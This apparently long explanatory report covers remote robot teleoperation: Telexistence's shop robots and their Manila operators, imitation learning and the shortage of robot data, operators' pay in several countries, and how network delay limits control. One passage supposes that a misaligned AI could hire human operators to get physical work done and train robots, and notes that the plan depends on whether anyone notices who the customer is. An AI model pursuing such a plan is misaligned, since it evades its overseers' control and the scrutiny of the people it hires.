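# Remote robot operators: the work, its limits, and whether an AI could hire them to build a robot workforce

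## What remote robot operation is and why robots still need people

In remote robot operation, a person in one place controls or helps a robot in another over a network. For example, when a robot loading drinks onto a refrigerated shelf in the back room of a Tokyo convenience store drops a can, someone in a Manila office building puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up with the robot's arm.

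Around 60 people in a Manila office watch robots in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores, day and night. The robots come from Telexistence, a Tokyo company, and work without human help most of the time. Rest of World reported this case, and Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes the report.

The person in Manila is doing teleoperation when she moves the robot's arm in real time, seeing through its cameras. If she only advised the robot or confirmed a choice, while the robot controlled its own motion, she would be providing remote assistance. A remote operator is anyone paid to do either, with robots or vehicles.

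### The parts of a teleoperation system

Every remote operation system has a robot, cameras, a network link, controls for the operator, and software at both ends. Telexistence's shop robot, the TX SCARA, is a good example because the company and its suppliers have described it in some detail.

The robot is an arm on a track behind the drinks shelves. Telexistence designed its joints and links to fit cramped back rooms, so shops don't have to rebuild anything. Several cameras scan the shelves for gaps, and the operator also sees through the robot's cameras. In the version Telexistence (2022) announced for 300 FamilyMart shops, a small computer in the robot's head sends the video, and a second one in its foot recognises the drinks and runs the arm automatically. Cloud software keeps the shop's stock and sales records and issues tasks of the form "take the product at A and put it at B".

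The operator uses a headset, hand controls and a computer fast enough to show three-dimensional video with little lag. Lag reduces accuracy, and a picture that trails behind the wearer's movements causes a kind of seasickness. Telexistence gave 50 milliseconds as its best time from the robot's camera to the operator's display, including the network. The full round-trip delay is longer, because the operator's command also has to travel back to the robot and the arm has to move before the picture changes.

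### From direct control to full autonomy

A person can control a robot's every movement, leave it to work alone, or use an arrangement somewhere in between. Restocking one bottle shows how these arrangements differ.

| Level of control | Which bottle goes where | Grip and arm movement | When a bottle topples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Operator chooses | Operator moves the controls and the arm copies | Operator sees it and picks it up |
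| Shared control | Operator chooses | Operator gives the rough motion; software turns the gripper and corrects the last few centimetres | Operator steers back to the bottle; software fits the grip |
| Remote assistance | Software chooses; operator confirms doubtful cases | Software | Software stops the arm and sends a picture; operator marks the bottle or approves a grip; software does the rest |
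| Full autonomy | Software | Software | Software detects the fall and recovers |

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) illustrates shared control, the least obvious of these, with a prosthetic wrist. As the hand approaches an object, a camera-based system keeps turning the wrist to the right angle, which is tedious to do manually. The wearer decides when to go on to the next phase and makes the final grasp.

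The levels also differ in what has to cross the network. In direct teleoperation, every small movement depends on the connection. Remote assistance sends only a picture and a decision, so a slow connection adds some waiting time but doesn't spoil the robot's grip.

The TX SCARA mostly switches between the top and bottom rows. In normal operation the company's software, Gordon, works out where to grip a bottle and plans its path to the shelf. When restocking fails, the robot switches to what the company calls Telexistence mode, and a person controls it. The company also advertises "hybrid" human and machine reaching and grasping, so some control may be shared within that mode. This abrupt handover is common. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) criticises most existing systems for treating teleoperation and autonomy as separate modes, and argues that construction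 work, with its many stages and constant contact, needs a level of control that shifts continuously.

Telexistence moved from remote control towards autonomy. In a 2019 booklet, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government imagined convenience stores staffed by robots, with operators in enough foreign time zones to keep the shops open all night. Telexistence described its 2020 shop robot, the Model-T, as "semi-autonomous" and "remote-controlled". A year later, the TX SCARA ran automatically by default, with an operator as the fallback.

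### Why manipulation is hard to automate

People still have to step in when the robot fails. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computers and so has a commercial interest in it, wrote in 2022 that the system restocked drinks automatically more than 98% of the time. A busy shop needs about 1,000 drinks a day, so a 2% failure rate would still mean 20 failures a day in that shop and 6,000 across 300 like it. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* later reported that people step in about 4% of the time, though that may be a share of working hours rather than of bottles.

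The work left to people includes recovering fallen drinks. The 2022 robot already had a model to detect them, but detection was easier than recovery. Telexistence (2025) explains that it kept remote operators because some errors, such as a drink rolling over inside the display shelf, are unpredictable and can each require a different recovery. Picking up a standing bottle is nearly the same task every time, but a fallen one may lie at any angle, wedged against its neighbours and perhaps wet, and the arm has to grip it without knocking over others.

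Much of the difficulty comes from contact. While an arm moves through empty air, its software can predict where it will be. Once the fingers touch something, the outcome depends on friction, how far the object gives, and what it is leaning against. Telexistence's engineers made more than 80,000 synthetic images to teach the robot to recognise drinks in different light and colours, but contact is much harder to simulate. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists friction, compliance, collision, deformation and sensor noise as things that simulators do not reproduce accurately, and finds that the gap between simulated and real interaction is worst in tasks that involve a lot of contact.

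People handle objects largely by feel. The skin of the hand is full of mechanoreceptors, which sense pressure continuously, and *Learning dexterity from humans* describes how they help a person apply the right force to an object. Robots have no equally good substitute. Some remote operation systems have force feedback, which reproduces the robot's contact forces at the operator's hand, but Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often get no tactile signal. Those operators have to judge by eye how hard the robot should squeeze.

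Robots also need people because so many different things can go wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) claims that no amount or diversity of training data will cover them all, because real settings are open-ended and keep changing, so a robot at work will eventually meet a situation that it handles badly. It seems right that this will happen eventually, but the claim leaves open how long it will take, which is what a firm that pays for operators mostly cares about.

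Recent results suggest that on narrow tasks the interval between human interventions can become long. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) reports that an industrial system achieved success rates above 90% on four benchmark tasks with no human interventions, and 99% after it kept running on the same kind of work. The system's developers ran these tests themselves. Outside the laboratory, the Beijing company Galbot opened three 24-hour robot-run shops in Hong Kong in September, according to CNA's *Hong Kong's first robot-run convenience stores draw curious shoppers* (2026). Two months later, the Chinese robot maker Agibot put six humanoids through a 24-hour shift in a working Shanghai shop. Two of them "weren't good enough to keep their jobs", according to the headline of TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

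### Learning from recordings, and the shortage of them

Engineers used to program a robot's movements by hand, and often still do. The newer method is to train a policy, which is software that turns camera images and joint readings into robot movements. The policy learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task, including the movements to copy. This is called imitation learning.

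Potter describes the procedure for the case where the person teleoperates the robot. While she folds a shirt, say, a computer records what the cameras see and what position the robot is in, moment by moment. In training, the policy gets the recording at one moment and has to predict the robot's next action, for instance a set of joint angles. The training program compares the prediction with what the person actually made the robot do, and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. In the simplest version, with $o_t$ for the images and joint readings at moment $t$, $a_t$ for the operator's action, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

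$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2 .$$

That sum doesn't measure whether the shirt ends up folded. The policy learns to copy what the operator did, including any clumsy movements, and it can't learn from contact forces if nobody recorded them.

A language model trains in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of a text, but people had already written the books, web pages and code it learns from for their own reasons. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that robot data, by contrast, does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Potter cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for the world's stock of usable text and finds no comparable public stock for robots.

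Robots have far less training data than language models. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a well-known pooled collection of robot data, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's training text. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg puts the gap at 100,000 years in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). The abstract of a talk at NYU explains that the words and images used to train today's large vision-language models come to something like 100,000 years when converted into time at customary rates. *Being-H0.5* (2026) assembles one of the larger robot collections from 30 types of robot, real and simulated, and it runs to 14,000 hours, or 1.6 years of continuous recording.

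These ratios are rough and depend heavily on the unit used. The same 14,000-hour collection contains 45.7 billion visual tokens. That is about 15% of the 300 billion or so text tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but well under 1% of what the largest models use now. Most of the visual tokens add little, because successive video frames of one table are nearly identical. Robot data is also less interchangeable than text, because a recording from one arm and gripper may be of limited use to a robot with a different body. There is a shortage of robot data, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much would end it.

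Roboticists disagree about whether more data is the answer. The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA among those who expect the methods behind chatbots to produce capable humanoids within a few years. Goldberg thinks the data gap will make progress slower than that. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they do commercial work. Until the robots improve, somebody has to deal with their failures.

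### The operator's two roles, and a possible new employer

The remote operator has two roles. She does the work that the robot cannot do yet, and she produces training data, because each rescue leaves a recording of a person solving a problem that the software could not. Telexistence has partnered with Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general-purpose robot policies, with the stated aim of fully automating the operators' manual recoveries by training on data from the shops. In 2025 Telexistence also announced a "Motion Data Factory" that would sell robot recordings to other companies from January 2026, priced by hours and difficulty.

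A small experiment shows how quickly retraining a robot on human interventions can reduce the need for people to take over. In *Recova* (2026), researchers trained a robot to draw a mahjong tile, let people take over when it failed, and retrained it on the results. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The experiment covered only one easy task and a handful of trials. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, people were still in control for 11% of the total station time.

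So far, remote operators have worked for companies run by people, but an AI could also be the employer. The strongest AI systems now reason well about many subjects but have no hands, and reasoning alone may not make up for that. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra roughly the remote operator's job in a household robotics contest. A trained policy ran the robot, a second model watched the cameras, and when the robot got stuck, Astra took over for a short recovery, at most three times per attempt. The team found no gain it could credit to these rescues. On one task, two runs scored 0.67 against the policy's usual 0.17, but Astra never stepped in during one of them. Two runs are also weak evidence. The team's final entry still used Astra, but to control the robot for entire attempts after practice on the task.

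An AI system that lacks dexterity might hire people by the hour to operate robots remotely. Firms already connect people in one country to robots in another, and a customer who can pay and give clear instructions over the internet may not need a body. The customer could get physical work done now and use the recordings to train robot control policies that need fewer people later. This would matter most with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, because dependence on human labor is one limit on what it could do. Whether the plan would work depends on how much skill operators lose by working remotely, what an hour of their work costs, how many robots each operator can keep running, how many hours of recordings a policy needs before people do a smaller share of the work, and how likely someone involved is to notice who the customer is.

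## Who operates robots from a distance, where, and for what pay

A company or AI system that wanted to hire remote operators today would find a small, mostly domestic market. The best-documented exception is the arrangement between Telexistence and Astro Robotics, a Manila company whose employees watch Telexistence's shop robots. It is also one of the few cases with public pay figures for the same job in two countries.

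### How the Telexistence job moved from Tokyo to Manila

In May 2022 Telexistence advertised for robot operators in Tokyo. SoraNews24 (2022) reported that the job paid 1,450 yen an hour ($11.41 at the time), rising to as much as 1,800 yen between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Operators would work nine-hour shifts on at least four days a week, including weekends and holidays. Applicants had to be familiar with virtual reality but needed no other IT skills. They also had to come to an office in the Kachidoki district, which puzzled people online, one of whom asked why someone who could get to the office wouldn't just go to the shop. Telexistence also wanted an overnight technical support engineer, who would earn 2,000 yen an hour and could work from home.

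By the end of 2023, Astro Robotics had more than thirty employees in Metro Manila controlling robots in Japan, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023). Its president, Juan Paolo Villonco, still called the operation a pilot. Astro Robotics found and trained the operators under an exclusive partnership with Telexistence, which designed the robots and had just signed up Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, to build them. Villonco wanted foreign companies to consider the Philippines for this kind of work, but unreliable internet connections were among the obstacles.

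The staff had roughly doubled by October 2025, when Rest of World published the report that made the arrangement widely known. The figures of about 60 operators and over 300 shops come from that report, as does the monthly pay of $250 to $315 that Slashdot repeats. Most later accounts also draw on it, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures.

A Tokyo operator on the minimum four shifts a week would have worked about 156 hours a month and earned about 226,000 yen, or $1,780 at the 2022 exchange rate. That is 5.6 to 7 times the Manila pay. The yen has since weakened. At 150 to the dollar, about its level in October 2025, the Tokyo pay is five or six times the Manila pay. The Manila operators' hours are not public. If they work a 48-hour week, which Philippine law allows before overtime, they earn $1.20 to $1.50 an hour.

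This pay is ordinary by local standards. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* compares it to a call-centre agent's. (Outsource Accelerator sells introductions to Philippine outsourcing firms, so it has an interest in making the industry look good, though it also quotes critics.) The pay is also close to Metro Manila's minimum wage, which rose to 695 pesos a day in July 2025, or about $260 to $315 for a month of 22 to 26 working days. The employer therefore saves money by hiring where wages are low, without needing to pay operators less than their neighbours. But the operators seem to get little or nothing extra for their skills. OhmyNews' *편의점과 로보택시, 노동의 자동화란?* reports that many of them have computing degrees and describes the jobs as insecure.

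Villonco says the move happened because few people in Japan want to stack shelves, and the high minimum wage makes those who do expensive. Human Progress, quoting the Rest of World report, gives Japan's caution about expanding immigration as another reason, since a remotely operated robot lets a shop use foreign labour without the country admitting a foreign worker.

However, only part of the shop worker's job has moved. Mynavi News' *ファミマが飲料補充ロボットを2027年1月から本格導入* (2026) reports that shop staff still load the "smart shelf" from which the robot takes the drinks. The SoraNews24 writer Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, suspected this from watching the robot. FamilyMart found in trials that the shelf and robot together cut the daily work of managing and restocking drinks by about 70%.

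FamilyMart plans to begin a much larger rollout in January 2027 with a newer robot, the TX GHOST, which can shelve up to 1,800 drinks a day. The rollout will start in the Tokyo, Kansai and Tokai regions and later go nationwide. The chain has about 16,000 shops, according to the South China Morning Post. If each needed as much human attention as the first 300, Astro Robotics or a competitor would have to employ about 3,200 people. That is probably too high, because the robots can now put fallen bottles back in place automatically, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots*. Dealing with fallen drinks was a large part of the Manila operators' job, so the number of operators could stay almost the same even if the number of shops grew fiftyfold.

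### Japan's older reasons for remote work

Long before anyone proposed operating robots from Manila, Japanese engineers were working on remote robots for everyday uses. In the 1980s and 1990s, according to the magazine Logic, these included housekeeping, care for the elderly and helping visually impaired people get around a city. Japan's labour shortage later gave this research a commercial purpose. In December 2018 the country had 168 jobs for every 100 people looking for one, and convenience stores were among the businesses struggling to find staff. The shortage will probably get worse, because Japan is expected to have almost 15 million fewer people of working age in twenty years' time (projection cited in Gioino, 2026).

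One response was to look for workers inside Japan who couldn't easily leave home. The government's Moonshot research programme has funded work on remotely controlled "avatars" since 2020. One of its stated reasons is that older people and people who look after children or relatives could take jobs they otherwise couldn't. The best-known example is a Tokyo café where people with disabilities work by operating robots remotely.

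The café belongs to OryLab, which the roboticist Kentaro Yoshifuji founded with two partners in 2012. Yoshifuji had spent long periods in hospital as a child, and in 2010 he built a robot that let him attend university classes remotely. The commercial version, OriHime, is 23 centimetres tall and has a camera, a microphone, a speaker and movable arms. A larger model on wheels serves customers. Operators use a computer, tablet or phone, and those who can hardly move can control a robot with their eyes. OryLab first tested the café in 2018 and opened a permanent one with 70 seats in 2021.

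About 80 people now work there remotely, according to Playtech's *Robotul de 23 de centimetri care schimbă vieți în Japonia*, which relays a CNN report. Their pay starts at Tokyo's minimum wage and rises with experience and responsibility. One of them, Aya Kaji, was an energy researcher until multiple sclerosis forced her to stop. She lost the ability to walk in 2022, found OryLab in 2024, trained for five months and now works about 20 hours a week. Her work includes guiding tourists around the Nihonbashi district through a robot that they carry.

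Even at Tokyo's minimum wage (1,226 yen an hour from October 2025), 20 hours a week comes to about $700 a month, more than twice what a Manila operator earns. Much of the difference is because café guests come to meet the person behind the robot, who has to speak Japanese and, on a tour, know the neighbourhood. Convenience store customers never meet the person who picked up the can, so that work can go wherever wages are lowest. It is also easier to automate, because customers won't notice that the person has gone.

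### Delivery robots, warehouse arms and diggers

Pavement delivery robots had operators abroad before shop robots did. Kiwibot, a startup with Colombian founders, used small wheeled robots to deliver food to students in Berkeley, California. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that people in Colombia chose the robots' paths, sending new waypoints every five to ten seconds, a form of shared control. The operators earned less than $2 an hour, which was above the Colombian minimum wage. Six years later, the Manila operators were earning a similar amount.

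Delivery companies have since tried to rely less on people. Coco, in Los Angeles, began with remote drivers and has used recordings of their trips to develop self-driving software. Serve Robotics, which grew out of Uber, designed its robots to drive themselves and keeps remote supervisors for situations the robots can't handle. Starship, whose engineers work mainly in Estonia, claims that its robots are autonomous 99% of the time, and staff there have helped robots that got stuck in other countries. Pay and staff numbers for all three companies are hard to find. The larger robotaxi business also uses workers abroad. Waymo has staff in the Philippines who advise its cars but don't drive them.

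In warehouses, people mostly provide remote assistance. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, makes software for robot arms that pick parcels out of a pile. When the software can't distinguish one parcel from the next, it sends a picture to a person the company calls a Crew Chief, who marks what to pick up. The company set up this service in San Antonio for customers elsewhere in the United States. The job could technically be done almost anywhere, because remote assistance tolerates a slow connection and requires no headset or special controls. An employer would have to weigh lower wages abroad against customers' worries about foreign access to their warehouses. The wage savings are also smaller when each person handles many robots.

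Heavy machinery is different because the main reason for operating it remotely is safety. An excavator driver at a mine or steelworks breathes dust, sits in constant vibration and may be in the way of falling rock. BuilderX, a Beijing company, fits diggers and loaders with cameras and controls so that the driver can work from an office. It has demonstrated remote control between Poland and Beijing, but as of June 2026 its customers had not moved the work to another country. The demonstration shows that a digger can respond to somebody thousands of kilometres away, but a site manager needs much more than that before handing a 30-tonne machine to a foreign contractor. Drivers also talk to surveyors, truck drivers and people on foot, and local authorities will want to know who was in charge if something goes wrong.

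Companies have long been willing to run machines from a distance within one country. Rio Tinto pays staff in Perth Australian wages to oversee driverless trucks at iron-ore mines about 1,500 kilometres away. Saving on wages is probably not the main attraction, since if it were, mining companies would have tried harder to move these jobs to places with lower pay.

### Humanoids at work and at home

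The newest jobs involve humanoids, and some are physically demanding. The University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* reproduces the opening of a June 2026 WIRED report on IO-AI Tech, a startup about 45 minutes north of central Shenzhen. Its workers wear headsets and motion-tracking gear, and humanoids intended for factories and convenience stores copy their movements. The company wants the robots to do useful work, while some operators elsewhere mainly produce recordings. Jiji Press's *Japanese Firms Launch AI School for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes such operators at a new centre near Tokyo, which has room for up to 40 Chinese-made humanoids. They use remote controls but work in the same building as the robots.

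1X, a robot maker founded in Norway and based in California, plans to have remote operators control robots in people's homes. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee, called an "expert", controls the robot and shows it how. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO around the time of the announcement found that a person was controlling everything she saw it do.

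The privacy terms matter more here than in a stockroom because the operator sees inside a home. At the launch, 1X promised that no operator would connect without the owner's approval, that owners could mark rooms as off limits, and that software could blur people in the picture. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, also said the company can't improve the robot without customers' data. A buyer who refuses every session therefore gets a less capable robot.

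These protections depend on 1X enforcing them. Blurring faces doesn't hide an address on an envelope, and if the bedroom is off-limits, operators can still see the kitchen where the family spends its time. Hiring operators in a cheaper country would be technically possible, but 1X would then have to persuade customers to let somebody abroad look around their homes, which is harder than persuading a business to let them see a fridge full of drinks.

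The table separates work that people already do across a border from work that could cross one. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Machine | Who employs the operators, and where | Task | Pay | Operators | Across a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop restocking arm | Astro Robotics, Manila | Recover dropped or stuck drinks in Japan | $250–315 a month | About 60 | Yes |
| Café and tour robots | OryLab, Japan | Greet, serve and guide visitors | From Tokyo's minimum wage | About 80 | No; the work needs Japanese |
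| Delivery robots | Kiwibot, Colombia (2019) | Choose paths for robots in California | Under $2 an hour | – | Yes |
| Warehouse arms | Plus One Robotics, Texas | Mark parcels that software can't separate | – | – | Could |
| Diggers and loaders | BuilderX's customers | Dig and load at dangerous sites | – | – | Could; demonstrated only |
| Working humanoids | IO-AI Tech, Shenzhen | Factory and shop tasks | – | – | Could |
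| Home humanoid | 1X | Chores the robot hasn't learned | – | – | Could, if owners accept it |

### A planetary market for manual work

In 2019 Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Mohammad Amir Anwar described a "planetary labour market" for digital work, in which clients and workers can find each other almost anywhere. This market favours clients, who can compare workers in dozens of countries, while each worker still has to cover the cost of living in one. Workers who have never met and live on different continents also find it hard to bargain together, so a client who dislikes one group's demands can hire another.

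Manual work used to be outside this market because the worker had to be where the object was. Teleoperation removes that requirement. Graham is concerned that workers who leave dangerous or unpleasant places exchange physical risks for risks related to surveillance and pay.

The point about surveillance seems right. A shop worker's boss sees her now and then, but a teleoperator's every movement passes through her employer's software, which can time her responses and record how often she drops something. Her employer can use the same recordings to train a robot's policy and to review her performance. Whether Astro Robotics uses its data to review performance is not public. Virtual reality can also make operators sick. Some operators have to work nights because the shops never close, but Manila is only one hour behind Tokyo, so they don't have to work at night to cover the Japanese daytime,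 as Philippine call-centre staff do to cover the American one.

The two cross-border cases with known pay, Kiwibot and Astro Robotics, both put operators near the local legal minimum. Wages can't fall much below that unless the work moves to a poorer country or employers treat operators as freelancers without a minimum wage. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, told Rest of World that IT firms are in a "race to the bottom" for cheap labour. That would mean operators in different countries bid against each other and pay fell as a result, and the evidence doesn't yet show this. The Telexistence case shows only that wages differ a great deal between Tokyo and Manila. Astro Robotics has had an exclusive partnership, so its case doesn't show such bidding, and nobody has published pay figures for the same job over several years.

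Remote operation also benefits some workers. Kaji has a job that she couldn't do in person. A digger driver who moves to an office no longer has to worry about rockfalls. For Filipinos, being able to stay at home matters a lot. The country's statistics agency counted about 2.2 million of them working abroad in 2023, and many see their children once a year or less. Villonco and Telexistence aimed from the start to offer foreign work that people could do without moving abroad.

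But an operator who stays in Manila doesn't earn a Japanese wage. A migrant with a visa to work in a Tokyo convenience store would earn at least the Tokyo minimum wage, several times what the remote operator earns for helping to run the same shop. Higher rent would take some of the difference, and many people would still prefer to stay in Manila. Japan decides how many of them can come, though, so they are choosing between the remote job and other work in Manila. It is fair to say that the robots create new jobs in Manila at the going rate, but not that these jobs are a substitute for migration.

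A University of Michigan professor quoted in Slashdot's summary called automation combined with offshoring a "double whammy" for workers in richer countries. Japanese convenience stores can't fill their jobs, so few people there are likely to have lost one to a worker in Manila. This concern would be stronger in a country where many people want the work. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the same university, expects people to remain part of a mixed workforce with robots, and describes their remaining job as watching the machines that replaced them.

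### How many operators there are

Nobody knows how many people do this work. The two headcounts in the table add up to about 140, but the true total is certainly much larger, because it also includes drivers of remote diggers, staff at delivery companies and the fast-growing number of people who operate humanoids to make recordings. For comparison, the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Astro Robotics' 60 operators are about one in 32,000 of those workers.

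Official statistics are unlikely to help soon. A remote operator may count as a call-centre agent, an IT worker or a driver, depending on the employer, and a freelancer may not appear at all. In SunStar's *PH needs to map workers powering AI, says expert*, the economist Alexis Antoniades makes a similar point about people who label data for AI systems, saying that governments need to record what tasks people do and where, as well as whether they have a job. Companies have little reason to publish the missing figures, because a robot that seems to work alone is easier to sell.

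An employer who wanted a thousand operators experienced in handling objects through a robot would therefore have to train most of them. Applicants without that experience should be much easier to find. Telexistence asked only for familiarity with virtual reality, and in Manila it competes for staff with call centres that pay about the same.

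## How distance limits control: delay, bandwidth and lost signals

The round-trip delay largely determines what an operator in Manila can do with a robot arm in Tokyo. Distance causes only part of that delay, because cameras, computers and motors also add to it.

### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a can rolls off a shelf. The robot's camera captures an image, a computer compresses it, and the network carries it to the operator's headset, which decompresses and displays it. She takes about 200 milliseconds to react. Her command then travels back over the network, and the motors start moving the arm.

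Glass-to-glass delay is the time an image takes to get from the camera's lens to the operator's screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) points out that measuring only the network delay misses much of it. In *TeleMultiStream*, Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the full delay by filming a panel of lights alongside the headset's image of it. On a wired local network, with almost no distance to cover, the delay was typically 66 milliseconds. Compressing the image took 4 milliseconds and decompressing it took 7. Most of the rest was spent waiting for the camera, copying and buffering images, and waiting for the display to refresh.

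Distance comes on top. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 5 microseconds per kilometre. Manila is about 3,000 kilometres from Tokyo and 11,200 from San Francisco, so for a round trip even a perfectly straight cable would add

$$2 \times 3{,}000 \times 5\ \mu\text{s} = 30\ \text{ms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 11{,}200 \times 5\ \mu\text{s} = 112\ \text{ms}.$$

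The table combines these minimums with the measurements from Lv and colleagues. It assumes that the robot takes 50 milliseconds to respond.

| Step | Manila to Tokyo | Manila to San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, buffering and display | 55 ms | 55 ms |
| Video encoding | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Video decoding | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| Video through fibre | 15 ms | 56 ms |
| Command through fibre | 15 ms | 56 ms |
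| Sending and receiving the command | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Robot response | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| **Round-trip delay** | **148 ms** | **230 ms** |
| Operator's reaction | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| **From an event to the robot's response** | **348 ms** | **430 ms** |

The arm in Tokyo responds 348 milliseconds after a can starts to fall, by which time the can has dropped about 60 centimetres. A worker at the shelf with the same reaction time as the operator would respond when it had dropped 20 centimetres, so she might catch it. The operator would have to pick it up after it landed.

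In this example fibre accounts for a fifth of the delay to Tokyo and about half of the delay to San Francisco. Its share is smaller when the equipment is slower. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) found a total delay of about 500 milliseconds for a vehicle on a 5G network, nearly 400 of which came from the camera and the vehicle's response. *TeleopLab* (2025), a system that lets students use a robot arm remotely, cut the arm's delay from 500 milliseconds to 10 by making its joints move faster. Lv and colleagues saved 14 milliseconds by setting the video hardware to run at its top speed, as much as they would have gained by moving the operator 1,400 kilometres closer.

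Real connections are slower than the fibre minimum because cables bend around coasts and routers hold data briefly. The actual delay is roughly one and a half to two times the minimum, which is 45 to 60 milliseconds for Tokyo and 170 to 225 for San Francisco. A 5G link at one end typically adds 10 to 30 milliseconds, or more when many people are using it.

Satellite delay depends mainly on height. A geostationary satellite orbits at 35,786 kilometres, and a command and the returning picture must each travel up and down, covering that distance four times. This takes at least 477 milliseconds at the speed of light. For the many internet satellites that orbit at about 550 kilometres, the same four trips take about 7 milliseconds, though ground stations and onward connections usually bring the total to several tens of milliseconds. In January 2026 a humanoid in Beijing sent live video through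 a low-orbit satellite while it collected and delivered a document. Antena 3's *Un robot umanoid cu AI, dezvoltat în China, a fost conectat* repeats the claim that there was no lag, which can't be literally true.

### What delay does to the operator

The first experiment on handling objects with a delayed robot arm is in Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*. They found that they could predict how long a simple task would take with a delay from how people performed without one. Two years later, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators worked out the same strategy for themselves. They made a move, waited to see what it had done, and then made the next one. This is called move-and-wait, and the time it takes is roughly

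$$T \approx T_0 + N(t_d + t_r),$$

where $T_0$ is the time the task takes without delay, $N$ is the number of times the operator stops to look, $t_d$ is the delay and $t_r$ is her reaction time. Each corrective move therefore costs slightly more than one delay. If she has to stop five times with a 3.5-second delay, she loses about 18 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this on an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He created a 3.5-second delay by running videotape from one recorder to another 26 inches away. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg, and the tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. The final positioning suffered most. Without the delay, the students judged depth by moving the object back and forth around its target, but they couldn't do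 this with the delay. Their hands also drifted during the waits, partly from breathing.

At delays well below a second people often don't stop, but they do slow down. The standard description of such movements is Fitts's law, which says that reaching a target takes longer the further away and the smaller it is. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, added delay to it:

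$$MT = a + (b + c\,L)\,ID, \qquad ID = \log_2\!\left(\frac{A}{W} + 1\right).$$

$MT$ is the movement time and $L$ is the delay. $ID$ is the task's difficulty in bits, calculated from the distance $A$ to the target and the target's width $W$. The constants are $a$, a fixed starting time; $b$, the time per bit without delay; and $c$, how much each unit of delay adds to the time per bit. In a test where eight people clicked on targets with a mouse, $a$ was 230 milliseconds, $b$ was 169 milliseconds per bit and $c$ was 1.03 per bit.

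A grasp in which the hand has to move 30 centimetres and stop within a space 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of $\log_2(16)$, or 4 bits. The formula gives a movement time of 0.9 seconds without delay, 1.1 seconds with a delay of 50 milliseconds, 1.5 seconds at 150 and 3.0 seconds at 500. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the longest delay in the experiment was 225 milliseconds. A robot arm would also take longer than a mouse pointer, which has no weight. Since $c$ is almost exactly 1, each bit of difficulty adds about one delay to the movement time. That fits with move-and-wait, because people seem to approach a target in a series of corrections, and a smaller target needs more of them.

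In *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, Ware and Balakrishnan found that the same kind of formula works for reaching in virtual reality. Delay in tracking the hand was critical to performance, but delay in tracking the head had little effect.

People also make more mistakes when there is a delay. In MacKenzie and Ware's experiment, the error rate rose from 3.6% with almost no delay to 11.3% at 225 milliseconds. A wrong click wastes a second or so, but a robot that fails to grasp a bottle may knock over the ones next to it.

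Fast tasks are the first to become impossible as delay grows. *ExtremControl* (2026) had people control a humanoid with a delay of about 50 milliseconds, then increased the delay to 200. The share of ping-pong balls they returned fell from 80% to 20%, and the time they could balance a ball fell from 7.3 seconds to 1.5.

Engineers often set the limit for comfortable control at about 250 milliseconds of delay. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* (2026), a review of robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, includes experiments in which operators clearly noticed delays above that level, and another in which they sensed a shorter one. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a small robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.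 This is weak evidence that shorter delays are harmless, because a small experiment can miss a small effect, and MacKenzie and Ware measured one at 75 milliseconds. Delay probably becomes hard to ignore at around 250 milliseconds, but it slows operators at much shorter delays too.

### Why force feedback can become unstable

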